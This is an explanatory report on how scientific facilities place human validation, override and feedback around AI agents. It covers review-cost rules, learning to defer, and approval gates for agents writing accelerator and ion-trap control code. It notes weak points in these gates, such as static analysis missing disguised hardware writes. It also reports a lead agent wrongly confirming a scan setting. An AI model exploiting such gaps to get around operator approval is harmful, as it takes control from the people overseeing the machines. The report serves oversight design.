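# Human validation, override and feedback in AI-run scientific facilities

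## Scientific facilities and the roles people have in their AI workflows

A scientific facility is a large shared instrument or computing service with its own operating staff, used by many research groups. Examples include particle accelerators, X-ray light sources, observatories, autonomous laboratories and research computing centres. Their staff have relied on conventional automation for decades, and some facilities now also use AI to interpret requests, tune instruments, run scans and prepare data for review. For each of these uses, a facility has to decide where a person must check, stop or correct the system. That decision depends partly on who works there and what they are responsible for.

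### An ordinary day at a light source

A synchrotron light source is an accelerator that produces intense light, mostly X-rays, for other people's experiments. At the Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, electrons start in a short linear accelerator, gain energy in a booster ring and circulate in a storage ring. There they emit light into about forty beamlines, as *Getting Started at the ALS* explains. A beamline is an experimental station with its own optics, sample stage and detectors. The Advanced Photon Source (APS) at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has 72 beamlines, 48 of which were accepting users in August 2025, according to *Upgraded APS Update* (2025).

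The users are mostly visiting researchers. They bring a sample and a question, and they depend on the facility's staff for a steady beam. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on metal–organic frameworks, studied these materials at many of the Advanced Light Source's beamlines (Advanced Light Source, 2025).

Control rooms work round the clock, staffed by operators, the people on shift who run the instrument or service. At SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, operators of the linear accelerator that feeds the laboratory's X-ray laser may start at 8 a.m., 4 p.m. or midnight, and they watch screens that track thousands of devices (SLAC, 2019). At particle detectors, the person who watches data quality is called a shifter. *Conduct of Operations Manual APS Main Control Room* (Flood, 2022) sets out who may decide what at the APS. The crew chief has authority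 over all accelerator operations during a shift, gives it up only through a formal handover, and may shut the machine down in an emergency before consulting anyone. Operators watch the displays and respond to alarms. Floor coordinators oversee the experiment hall and relay its requests to the control room. System engineers look after particular equipment and need the crew chief's authorization before starting work on it. Some of these details may have changed, because the APS has rebuilt its storage ring since the manual was written. The project won final approval in January 2026, according to *APS Upgrade Update* from HPCAT, which runs several beamlines there.

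Rick Bloemhard, writing as operations group leader at the ALS, reports that one or two operators staff the control room at any hour, and that new operators need up to a year of training before they may work a shift alone. He adds that when something breaks, operators have to weigh their wish to understand the fault against the users' need to get light back quickly. *Operator Roles at the Australian Synchrotron*, by McGilvery and LeBlanc, reports that accelerator operators there also support beamline users after hours. An AI system that asks for approval at night may therefore be asking a single person who has several other jobs at that moment.

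All of these people work through the control system, the software that reads and sets a facility's hardware. One widely used control system is the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS). Its basic unit is the process variable, a named value, such as a magnet's current, that a program can read and sometimes write. Writing a new value to that variable changes the magnet's current. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the APS accelerators share a single control system with a few million channels.

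Several layers of protection limit what a mistaken command can do to the machine. Machine managers at the APS set an operating envelope well inside the safety envelope that the US Department of Energy approves, and according to Flood the software and hardware limits are tighter still. Interlocks, which are hardware or low-level software devices, also block dangerous actions whatever the operator or the AI requests. Flood tells operators to believe instrument readings unless someone has shown the instrument to be faulty, and to compare related indicators when in doubt. This rule probably should not extend to an AI system's conclusions, which can be wrong even when every sensor the system relies on is working.

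### Six steps from goal to lesson

An experiment, a tuning session and a computing job all go through roughly the same six steps. Facilities now use AI at or near each step, often as an AI agent, which is a language model that plans a task and carries it out by calling software tools, including instrument controls. Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the APS, give an example for each step.

1. **Set a goal.** Someone decides what to measure or improve. At the Bionanoprobe, an X-ray microscope, a program searches fluorescence images for regions that deserve a closer scan. A language model first interprets what the researcher is looking for, and the program keeps that intent in a structured record for later decisions. A constraint that the record omits is unavailable to those decisions unless someone supplies it separately.

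2. **Plan.** The goal becomes a sequence of measurements or settings. AutoPILOT, a chat assistant under development for three sectors of the APS, looks up the available devices and scan procedures and drafts commands. The user reviews each command before it joins the queue or runs.

3. **Act on the instrument or computer.** At the 26-ID nanoprobe, a user asked an agent for a fine scan around the centre of an interface, the boundary between two regions of a patterned device. The agent located the boundary in earlier overview images, fitted a straight line to it, computed the coordinates of its centre and issued one scan command.

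4. **Record data.** Some signals in the accelerator change too fast for the archive to store continuously, so staff capture them only on request. An agent can now configure and fire that capture, which means that it also affects what evidence will exist afterwards.

5. **Certify and release the data.** Someone decides that a result is sound enough for others to use. Dr. XAS is an agent for X-ray absorption spectroscopy, which measures how strongly a sample absorbs X-rays at different energies. Established software does the numerical fitting, and the agent presents the fit with its uncertainties, fixed assumptions and diagnostic plots. It prepares the material for certification, and the expert still makes the judgement.

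6. **Learn from the outcome.** An agent surveyed two years of archived data to find which beam position monitors had failed most often. A system expert checked the procedure, and staff then packaged it as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can load and repeat.

These accounts come from people who build and run the systems, and Du and colleagues give no error rates for them. The accounts establish that AI is present at each step, but not how often it is right. Errors are also more serious at some steps than others. A poor draft wastes a minute of the user's time, whereas a poor scan may use up beam time or harm the sample.

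### Validation, override and feedback

People enter this workflow in three ways, which differ mainly in timing. Validation is a person's check of a proposed action before it takes effect, or of a finished output before it is released. It happens between planning and acting, as when a user reads AutoPILOT's draft, and again at certification, as when an expert inspects a fit from Dr. XAS.

Override means that a person stops, reverses or replaces what an AI system is doing or has decided. It mostly happens while the system is acting. Du and colleagues recommend that an agent have exclusive control of hardware while moving it, so that no other program sends competing commands, and that the operator be able to take over immediately.

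Feedback is a person's label, correction or comment that the facility stores and uses to change the system's later behaviour. It takes effect after the event, in the sixth step.

A single remark can serve two of these purposes. Suppose that a user rejects a drafted scan because the exposure would damage the sample. The rejection is validation, and it protects that sample. It becomes feedback only if someone stores the reason and puts it to use. Otherwise, the assistant may well draft the same scan for the next user. The stored reason also needs validation, because the user may have been mistaken, or right only about that one material. Du and colleagues therefore want experts to review and approve every proposed update before it becomes authoritative, with a way to undo it later.

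### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot proceed past a given step until a person acts. A human is on the loop when the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system proceeds and nobody can intervene in time.

Many writers use "human in the loop" much more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorizes consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies judgements that developers use for further training. These roles correspond fairly closely to override, validation and feedback, so two facilities can both claim a human in the loop but have quite different arrangements. Mitchell and colleagues also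 doubt that having a person present is enough, partly because long use of automation erodes the skills needed for supervision.

Whether people are in, on or out of the loop depends on which action is being described. Fast orbit feedback at the APS automatically keeps the electron beam on its path, and is "feedback" only in the engineering sense of continuous correction. People are out of the loop for any single correction because nobody could approve them one by one. They are on the loop for the system as a whole, because staff decide where to enable it and can watch how the beam behaves. A claim about human control therefore has to specify which decision people control.

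### Two finer scales of automation

Three categories are coarse, and researchers had drawn finer distinctions long before AI agents existed. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which examined how people control remote underwater vehicles and manipulators and described ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later restated the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table paraphrases it and adds the nearest loop term for each level.

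| Level | Division of work | Nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help from the computer | No automation |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of alternatives | In the loop |
| 3 | The computer narrows the alternatives to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative | In the loop |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
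| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person | On the loop |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | The computer acts and determines whether to inform the person | Out of the loop |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

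The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most in a control room, because an operator who is busy elsewhere delays the action at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6 by not responding. The loop terms fit level 7 least well, since a person can intervene there only if the action lasts long enough or is reversible.

A single number for the level of automation describes who chooses and who acts, but not who gathered the information behind the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system may be highly automated in analysis but barely so in action. They also argued that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it, and that it can require new kinds of coordination from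 the operator.

A fault search at the APS illustrates the four functions. The electron beam was moving slightly at 60 Hz, the frequency of mains electricity in the United States, which made electrical equipment a natural suspect. Du and colleagues describe what an agent did about it:

- **Information acquisition:** the agent configured and triggered a capture of fast signals. This function was highly automated.
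- **Information analysis:** the agent searched the waveforms for a 60 Hz component. It found a pattern common to one family of magnets, and one power supply whose signal stood well above the others. This too was highly automated.
- **Decision and action selection:** that power supply is now due for inspection. Du and colleagues do not say who put it on the schedule, but under the procedure in Flood's manual an engineer requests such work, a person with approval authority accepts it and the crew chief authorizes the start. The agent's finding then amounts to a suggestion, about level 4.
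- **Action implementation:** the inspection is work for people, at level 1.

Neither "autonomous" nor "human-controlled" describes this system well. The greatest risk is in the analysis, because if the agent identifies the wrong power supply, engineers will inspect the wrong one even though they have full authority over the inspection. Having a person check the waveforms would protect against that error, but requiring a signature on the work request probably would not.

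In another APS task, an agent measures the quality of the beam in the injector by selecting a configuration, starting an existing magnet scan and returning the fitted results. Here action implementation is automated as well, but the agent runs a routine that staff had already validated instead of writing the scan logic itself, so people did much of their checking before the agent was involved.

### What sets facilities apart

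Offices and software companies also have to decide what an AI agent may do without asking, but three features of scientific facilities make it harder for them to reuse decisions made elsewhere.

Some observations cannot be repeated. A gravitational wave from two merging black holes passes the Earth once, and if the alert about it is late or false, astronomers lose a chance to follow it up with telescopes. At a light source the loss is usually smaller, but X-rays can alter a delicate sample, and visiting groups have limited beam time. An override can stop a bad scan but cannot undo damage to the sample, which is a reason to put more weight on validation before the scan.

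One mistake can also affect many users. A wrong command at one beamline wastes one group's time, but a wrong command from an agent that controls the accelerator can disrupt every beamline. In the final run of 2025, the Advanced Photon Source had 49 faults over 1,953 scheduled hours, with a mean recovery time of 1.83 hours, according to its *Summary of FY2026 Operational Statistics* (2026). If all 48 beamlines that were open in August had been taking data, they would have lost a combined 88 hours or so of beam time to an average fault. These were faults of every kind, and nothing suggests that AI caused them, but an agent's error that stopped the accelerator could cause similar losses, mostly for people who had no part in approving the command.

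The time available for a decision ranges from microseconds to weeks. The first stage of event selection at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle collider near Geneva, has a few microseconds to keep or discard a collision. Staff have minutes or hours to respond to a fault in a storage ring; according to Flood, the crew chief defers to the group leader once downtime passes two hours. Repairs can wait weeks for a maintenance period. At the APS, user runs typically last eleven to twelve weeks, with five to six weeks of maintenance between them. An engineer therefore has time to study an agent's advice about next month's repairs, but nobody can approve a microsecond decision as it happens, so people control those decisions by setting the rules in advance and examining the results afterwards.

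## How to decide which steps need a person

Human review prevents some losses, but it takes time and sometimes blocks sound work. To decide whether a step needs a person, a facility can first use a short formula to estimate whether review would prevent more loss than it causes. Some decisions, such as what to study, do not fit the formula and need separate treatment.

### A cost rule for review

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action that a person could check before it takes effect. Let p be the chance that the proposal is wrong and L the loss if a wrong proposal goes ahead. Without a check, the expected loss per proposal is p·L. A reviewer catches only a share d of the errors, so review reduces the expected loss by p·d·L.

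The facility pays c, the reviewer's time plus any delay, on every proposal, right or wrong. Reviewers also reject some sound proposals. If they reject a fraction f of the sound ones, and each mistaken rejection costs R, these mistakes cost (1 − p)·f·R on average. Review pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·R

Published figures from the Advanced Light Source (ALS) are enough to estimate L. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes the Accelerator Assistant, an AI agent that turns plain-language requests from staff into data searches, scripts and changes to machine settings. The paper reports that when the beam is interrupted, more than 40 beamlines each lose at least 30 minutes, and potentially several hours. The minimum loss is therefore about 30 × 40 = 1,200 beamline-minutes, where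 one beamline-minute is a minute of lost beam at one beamline.

The other values in the table below are illustrative assumptions. They count a minute of an operator's time as one beamline-minute, which is debatable.

| Quantity | Change to an accelerator setting | Read-only query |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of error | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| d, share of errors caught | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| L, loss from an uncaught error | 1,200 (published minimum) | 10 |
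| c, cost of review and delay | 2 | 2 |
| f, rate of wrong rejections | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| R, cost of a wrong rejection | 10 | 10 |
| Expected saving, p·d·L | 16.8 | 0.14 |
| Expected cost, c + (1 − p)·f·R | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Value of p at which review breaks even | about 0.3% | about 33% |

Under these assumptions, reviewing a change to the accelerator saves nearly seven times what it costs, and it would still be worthwhile if the agent made only one error in 300 proposals. Reviewing a read-only query would be worthwhile only if at least a third of the answers were wrong. The ALS configuration makes the same distinction. It requires an operator's approval for every write to the control system, while read-only analysis is the baseline mode.

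The result for writes depends on the example's assumption that every wrong write interrupts the beam, when many would probably only spoil a measurement. If only one wrong write in ten interrupted the beam and the rest did no harm, the average loss would fall to 120 beamline-minutes, and review would save 1.7 beamline-minutes but lose 2.5. A three-hour outage would instead raise L to 7,200. The time lost to delay can also change the answer. When the beam is already down and all 40 beamlines are waiting for a repair, a two-minute review loses 80 beamline-minutes, so it breaks even only if nearly 10% of the proposed repairs are wrong.

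A read-only query can also be risky if a later step acts on its result. In one test at the ALS, the Accelerator Assistant searched three days of archived data for the smallest and largest gaps of the insertion devices, the magnet arrays that produce X-rays for the beamlines. It then moved the devices through that range while measuring the size of the beam. An error in the search would have given the wrong range for the movement, so whoever approves the movement needs to see the range and where it came from.

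### What the rule needs and rarely has

Facilities seldom know p, the probability of an error. A stated probability is calibrated if it matches the observed error rate, so that about 2% of outputs with a stated 2% chance of error turn out wrong. Checking calibration for rare errors takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%, staff would need about 1,000 comparable and independent actions without an error. If the developers then replace the model, much of that record may no longer apply.

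The reviewer's catch rate, d, is even harder to obtain. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A bad command that a reviewer spots but cannot stop in time does not count towards d. Staff could measure d by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. The assumed 0.7 may be too high, since reviewers tend to catch fewer errors as they grow tired or come to rely on the system.

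*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a single scientist directing a team of AI agents at the National Synchrotron Light Source II in New York State. A lead agent assigned measurement, analysis and the choice of the next point to measure to specialist agents. The team kept every message from three sessions totaling more than 50 active hours, and an automated audit identified who had introduced and who had noticed each corrected error. Of the corrected errors that the specialist agents had introduced, the scientist caught 12% in each of the first two sessions and 26% in the third.

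These percentages don't estimate d, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed, and the agents caught many errors before the scientist had a chance to. The individual cases are more useful. In the third session, the scientist had asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was in place. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent corrected the code. Reading the configuration would not have revealed the fault. The scientist also noticed curve fits where there was no valid peak. A reviewer's d therefore depends partly on whether the facility shows them results or only settings.

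The agents also caught two of the scientist's errors, a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. All this evidence comes from one scientist at one beamline. Language models did most of the labelling, though human annotators confirmed between 62% and 86% of the sampled chains of events.

### Sending some cases to a person

If a model attaches a probability to each output, a facility's software can use those probabilities to choose which cases a person reviews. The oldest version of this idea is the reject option, which allows a classifier to return no answer. In a study of machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk.

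Chow's rule determines when a classifier should decline to answer, which is called rejection. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection k. The expected penalty for answering is 1 minus the probability of the most likely class, so the classifier should reject whenever that probability is 1 − k or less, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out. With k = 0.1, the classifier answers only when it is more than 90% confident. Rejection is never worthwhile if k exceeds 0.5, the average penalty for a random guess between two classes, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021).

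Chow's rule is a special case of the cost rule. With a perfect reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0), review is worthwhile when p is greater than c/L. For a write at the ALS, that threshold is 2/1,200, or about 0.17%, compared with 0.3% for the imperfect reviewer in the table.

The method depends heavily on good probabilities, but these are usually unknown in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If the agent's confidence is less reliable for magnets than for vacuum equipment, for example, a facility could set a different threshold for each.

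Even with perfect probabilities, the reject option accounts for how likely the model is to be wrong, but not how likely the person is to be right. Learning to defer accounts for both. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras and colleagues (2017) trained models that could pass a case to a decision-maker and took the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses into account. At each rate of deferral, these models were more accurate than those using ordinary rejection, and the best of them outperformed both the decision-maker and a baseline model working alone.

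Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the approach a firmer theoretical basis. Their method jointly learns a classifier, which supplies an answer, and a rejector, which determines whether the model or the expert should answer. It learns about the expert from samples of the expert's decisions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferral as α times the expert's error plus a fixed amount β for consulting the expert. The best policy is to defer when the model's chance of error exceeds β plus α times the expert's chance of error.

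Two invented cases, both with k = 0.1, α = 1 and β = 0.02, show how the methods differ. In the first, a detector image is badly blurred, and the model has a 40% chance of misreading it and an expert a 45% chance. The reject option sends the image to the expert, who is more likely to be wrong, while learning to defer leaves it with the model because 0.40 is less than 0.47. Taking the image again may well be the best course. In the second, the image contains an artefact that experienced staff know well, and the model has a 5% chance of error and the expert a 1% chance. The reject option accepts the model's answer because the model is 95% confident, while learning to defer sends the image to the expert because 0.05 is more than 0.03.

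The second method is attractive for a facility, but it requires records of how particular people handled similar cases, along with the correct answers. Crews also change every shift, so a rule fitted to one expert may work poorly for the next. Research on this problem continues, for instance in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

### When a person improves on the AI

Both methods assume that the person adds something. The broadest evidence on this comes from outside scientific facilities, which do not seem to have run comparable experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages in standard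 deviations, corrected for small samples.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). There were losses on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options and a gain of 0.19 on tasks that involved creating content. The gain was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

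Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same interface, and an AI with the same 73% accuracy, on several tasks. People classified 81% of bird images correctly alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. They were only 55% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI's score. Under the cost rule, human review was not worthwhile on the hotel task, because people rejected more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

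Generative AI has not reversed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code newer experiments with generative systems, and gathered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this analysis was exploratory, and the division of labour may not have been the cause. People audited the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

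For facilities, these findings are evidence against giving a person a general veto over a task that the AI does better, and for splitting the task so that each does the part it is better at. They do not settle whether a person is needed to guard against rare, expensive failures, because the experiments mostly measured average performance on tasks such as classification, and their results varied widely. An operator who slightly lowers average tuning quality could still be worth having if they prevent one long outage a year.

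### Considerations outside the formula

A step may not need prior review if staff can restore the old setting within seconds. The loss L is then small, and an operator who watches and can override may protect the machine as well as one who approves each step. Staff cannot undo a scan that damages the sample. Average loss is also a poor guide when the worst outcome is extreme. A facility may reasonably require approval for an action with a minute chance of destroying a component that takes a year to replace, even if the expected loss is small.

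Review also has to finish before the action is due. Facilities rely on interlocks for the fastest hazards and on operating limits for fast routine corrections. Operating limits are bounds on settings, actions and rates that people fix in advance, and a system may act within them without approval. *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator* (2026) proposes extending this arrangement to the whole machine, with AI managing complexity at machine speed and people providing strategic oversight, but it offers no operating record.

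Choosing a scientific goal raises a different difficulty, because p is meaningful only if there is a correct answer. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), which draws on interviews with operators at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, notes that beam quality is sometimes subjective and varies by experiment. Without an alarm or a request from an experimenter, operators decide for themselves how finely to tune, and one said that operators are pickier when a shift is quiet. An AI system could tune to any of these standards, but someone has to decide which is worth the time.

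In the sessions at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, measured in tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but 58–72% of the messages whose main purpose was to put forward an idea. In one session the scientist noticed an extra peak in the data, and the team then used it to guide the measurements and find the boundary of a region in the sample. The lead agent still made more than half of all decisions, so the scientist could evidently keep control of the goals without making most of the choices along the way.

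Novelty makes p harder to estimate, because past performance is a poor guide to a new sample, a rebuilt magnet or a fault that nobody has seen before. *Humans in the loop* (Sundermier, 2025) reports that operators at SLAC still handle rare and unexpected situations, because AI systems often perform poorly where data are scarce. This is the laboratory's own account and gives no measured comparison. Novelty may also lower d, so the choice of reviewer matters: an inexperienced operator may be no better than the software at recognizing a strange situation.

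### Finding where expertise matters

SLAC has studied this question in its own control room. In *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators*, Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues (2024) analysed about 350,000 electronic log entries from 2009 to 2022. They focused on how operators tune the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), the laboratory's X-ray laser, by adjusting 27 parameters to make the X-rays brighter. They used language-processing software to compare the entries with a training article on tuning, and kept 2,088 entries written by 67 operators. They then drew a network of the parameters for each level of operator experience, with stronger links between parameters that appeared together in more entries.

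Operators at every experience level sorted the parameters into roughly the same three groups: beam transport, beam energy and compression, and a mixed remainder. More experienced operators linked the groups more strongly. Links between groups had on average 0.27 times the weight of links within them for novices (less than a year of experience), compared with 0.43 for experts (more than four years). The novices' strongest link joined two neighbouring adjustments in the undulator, the row of magnets where the electrons emit X-rays, while the experts' strongest link joined the undulator to a compression stage more than a mile upstream, whose setting affects how the beam enters the undulator. *Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025), a follow-up using the same logs, found that the structure changed more between novices and operators with intermediate experience than between those operators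 and experts.

Experience also changed how prominent some adjustments were, especially those to two sets of magnets far upstream. These magnets have more dramatic and less predictable effects than other controls, and Rahman and colleagues think that operators gain the confidence to use them over time. In the cost rule, such adjustments probably have a high p and a high L, and a novice reviewer would have a low d. An AI proposal that adjusts these magnets, or that affects two distant parts of the machine, should therefore go to an experienced operator. A proposal that stays within one familiar group could go to whoever is on shift.

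That recommendation is an inference, because the study measured what operators wrote, not how well they tuned. The logs omit most machine data and control-room conversation, and experts supervise novices, including in what they log. *eLog analysis for accelerators* (2025), which covers four American laboratories, also reports that the volume and varying formats of logbooks make relevant information hard to retrieve.

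The SLAC team partly filled these gaps by watching people work. According to Sundermier, the researchers recorded screens, machine data and operators' actions during tuning sessions, then asked the operators for their reasons. The recordings helped identify which parts of the interface mattered most. Another facility could also start with logs to find the adjustments that novices and experts treat differently, then record sessions that involve those adjustments. The interviews would show what an expert looks at before accepting a change, and an approval screen should display the same information.

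### Roles for common tasks

Beam tuning can require a person to fill several roles at once. Poitevin (2026), in *ILLUMINE, Agents, and the Path to Closed-Loop Control at LCLS*, says that a stable beam there still depends on skilled operators' time, and describes work on language-model assistants that let operators ask questions and issue goals. Ravichandran (2026), in *Online Deployment and Operational Experience of ML-Based Beam Tuning*, draws on work at a heavy-ion accelerator at Argonne and says that a tuning tool must incorporate the operations team's safety protocols and redundancies. A person may thus set the target, watch the routine steps and approve only the unusual ones.

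The table applies the cost rule and the other considerations to common tasks. Its assignments are judgements, and a facility that has measured its own error rates may have good reason to choose differently.

| Task | What decides the matter | Role for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Search archived data or manuals | A wrong answer usually costs minutes | No prior review; the person who asked judges the answer, and staff check a sample |
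| Use the result of a search to set hardware | The error carries over into the machine | In the loop: an operator approves the setting and sees its source |
| Change an accelerator setting outside a tested routine | One error can interrupt every beamline | In the loop: an operator approves the change |
| Tune within operating limits | Steps are small, frequent and easy to reverse | On the loop: an operator watches and can take over |
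| Make a tuning change that affects distant parts of the machine | Effects are hard to predict, and novices may miss them | In the loop: an experienced operator approves it |
| Correct the beam's orbit or select collisions in microseconds | Nobody can respond in time | Out of the loop for each decision; staff set the rules and examine the results |
| Scan a delicate or irreplaceable sample | Nobody can undo the damage | In the loop before the first exposure, then on the loop within a dose limit |
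| Use a new procedure or a rebuilt instrument | No record exists from which to estimate p | In the loop until staff have measured its errors |
| Restart a failed computing job | Repeating it is cheap unless it overwrites data | On the loop; approval before any deletion |
| Release data for others to use | Errors spread into other people's work | In the loop: an expert certifies the data, with software checks first |
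| Choose or change the scientific goal | There is no correct answer to check against | A person decides; the AI may propose |

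## Approving an AI agent's actions before they run

Several tasks in the last table call for an operator to approve an AI agent's actions before they run. The software for these tasks needs an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person accepts or rejects it. Depending on the facility, the operator may see a plan, a finished script or a single command, and each makes some errors easy to notice and hides others.

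### One request at the Advanced Light Source

The Accelerator Assistant at the Advanced Light Source (ALS) runs on Osprey, a Berkeley Lab framework for connecting AI agents to control systems. Staff use the assistant through a web chat or a command line, and each person logs in under their own name. Hellert and colleagues trace how the system handled the request that led to the insertion-device scan described earlier. An expert operator wanted to know whether the electron beam's vertical size depends on the direction in which the magnets are moving, an effect known as hysteresis.

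The operator asked for a script that would move each device from its largest gap of the last three days to its smallest and back, with 30 points across the range. After each move, the script would wait five seconds and then measure the beam five times at 5 Hz. Each device has about 60 gap settings at roughly six seconds each, so it takes at least six minutes. The full measurement takes about an hour.

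The assistant first condensed the conversation into a short description of the task. It then classified each of its tools as relevant or irrelevant and described only the relevant ones to the planner, a language model. The planner wrote a complete plan before the assistant called any tools. Such a plan lists every step with its inputs and outputs, which makes clear, for example, that the scan depends on the archive search. According to Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, in *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source*, the assistant presented the plan to the operator and began work only after the operator approved it.

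One step was to find the right process variables. The ALS has more than 230,000, and a component called the PV Finder searches a database of about 10,000 important ones. It splits a request into separate lookups, such as "ID gap" and "beam size", and uses a small fixed set of commands to match each to exact channel names. A mistake here could be hard to notice because the remaining steps might run without errors on the wrong variable.

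A small language model turned "last three days" into exact dates, and the assistant fetched the archived gap values. It then wrote code in three stages. The model described what the script should achieve, defined the form of the results, and wrote the minimum code that would satisfy both. It went through these stages three times, once each for the code to calculate the range of gaps, run the scan and draw the plot.

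Before a script runs, Osprey uses static analysis, which examines code without executing it, and a search for known patterns to identify commands that write to hardware. Scripts with such commands run in a separate mode, where the ALS rule on operator approval applies. The scripts run in containers, isolated environments with limited permissions, and Osprey stores the code, the results and a log for every run.

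An operator at the ALS can therefore stop such a scan when reviewing either the plan or the script. The plan cannot include the actual range of gaps, because the archive search has not yet run when the plan appears. Only the script, or the data it loads, can show how far the magnets will move, so an operator who studies the plan but accepts the script unread approves the scan without checking that range.

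Other facilities can configure Osprey differently. An earlier version of its *Human Approval* documentation lists three settings for Python code: no approval, approval of all code, and approval only of code that writes to EPICS. In the current version, the last setting covers writes to control systems in general. Osprey's documentation also describes a facility-wide mode that can override the setting for a single capability. Asking only about writes reduces the number of prompts, but if the software failed to recognize a write, no prompt would appear, though the container's permissions might still block the command.

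The scan found no visible hysteresis, as the physicists had expected. Hellert and colleagues report that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours, about a hundredfold reduction. The figure for manual work is an estimate of how long such a task typically takes, and nobody timed an expert doing this one by hand. Berkeley Lab reports the same saving for "typical machine-physics use cases", but the published paper demonstrates it on one task, chosen as representative.

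The test shows that the whole sequence can work on a production accelerator with operator approval in place. It gives no error rate, no count of the plans or scripts that operators rejected or corrected, and no review times, so it can't be used to estimate any of the quantities in the cost rule. Berkeley Lab says that other accelerators, fusion facilities and major observatories are adopting Osprey, which indicates demand but is little evidence of how well the gate catches errors.

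### Checking what a program would do

Static analysis can miss a dangerous action because it examines the text of a program, and the same action can be written in many ways. For example, a script that raises a voltage by 0.1 V in a loop that runs 200 times has no dangerous value on any line, but it raises the output by 20 V. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that instead checks the hardware operations a program would produce. The team built it for a laboratory at Duke University, not a large shared facility, but tested it far more thoroughly than any facility has reported testing its own gate.

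The laboratory traps a calcium ion and a molecular ion together and manipulates them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes new programs for ARTIQ, the software that controls the lasers, voltages and pulses. Every tool call the agent makes needs an authorization token, a digital permit that works only once and only for that exact call, so the agent cannot use it for a different program.

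Most tokens come from an automatic review. The software first rejects any program that contains a command on a forbidden list, such as one that opens a route into the host computer. It then runs the program on a simulator, which lists every hardware operation without touching the apparatus. The software compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with limits that an operator has set for that device. It issues a token if everything is within limits and otherwise blocks the program.

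An operator steps in when this procedure is unsuitable or reaches no answer. Operators personally authorize actions that could do irreversible damage and other drastic actions, such as switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which loses all the ions. They also authorize calls to instruments the simulator does not cover, such as a waveform generator that the agent used to cancel magnetic noise from the mains. If the simulator is unavailable, the software blocks the program and refers it to an operator. Some hardware is off limits to the agent altogether. The gate refuses any program that operates the oxygen supply, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

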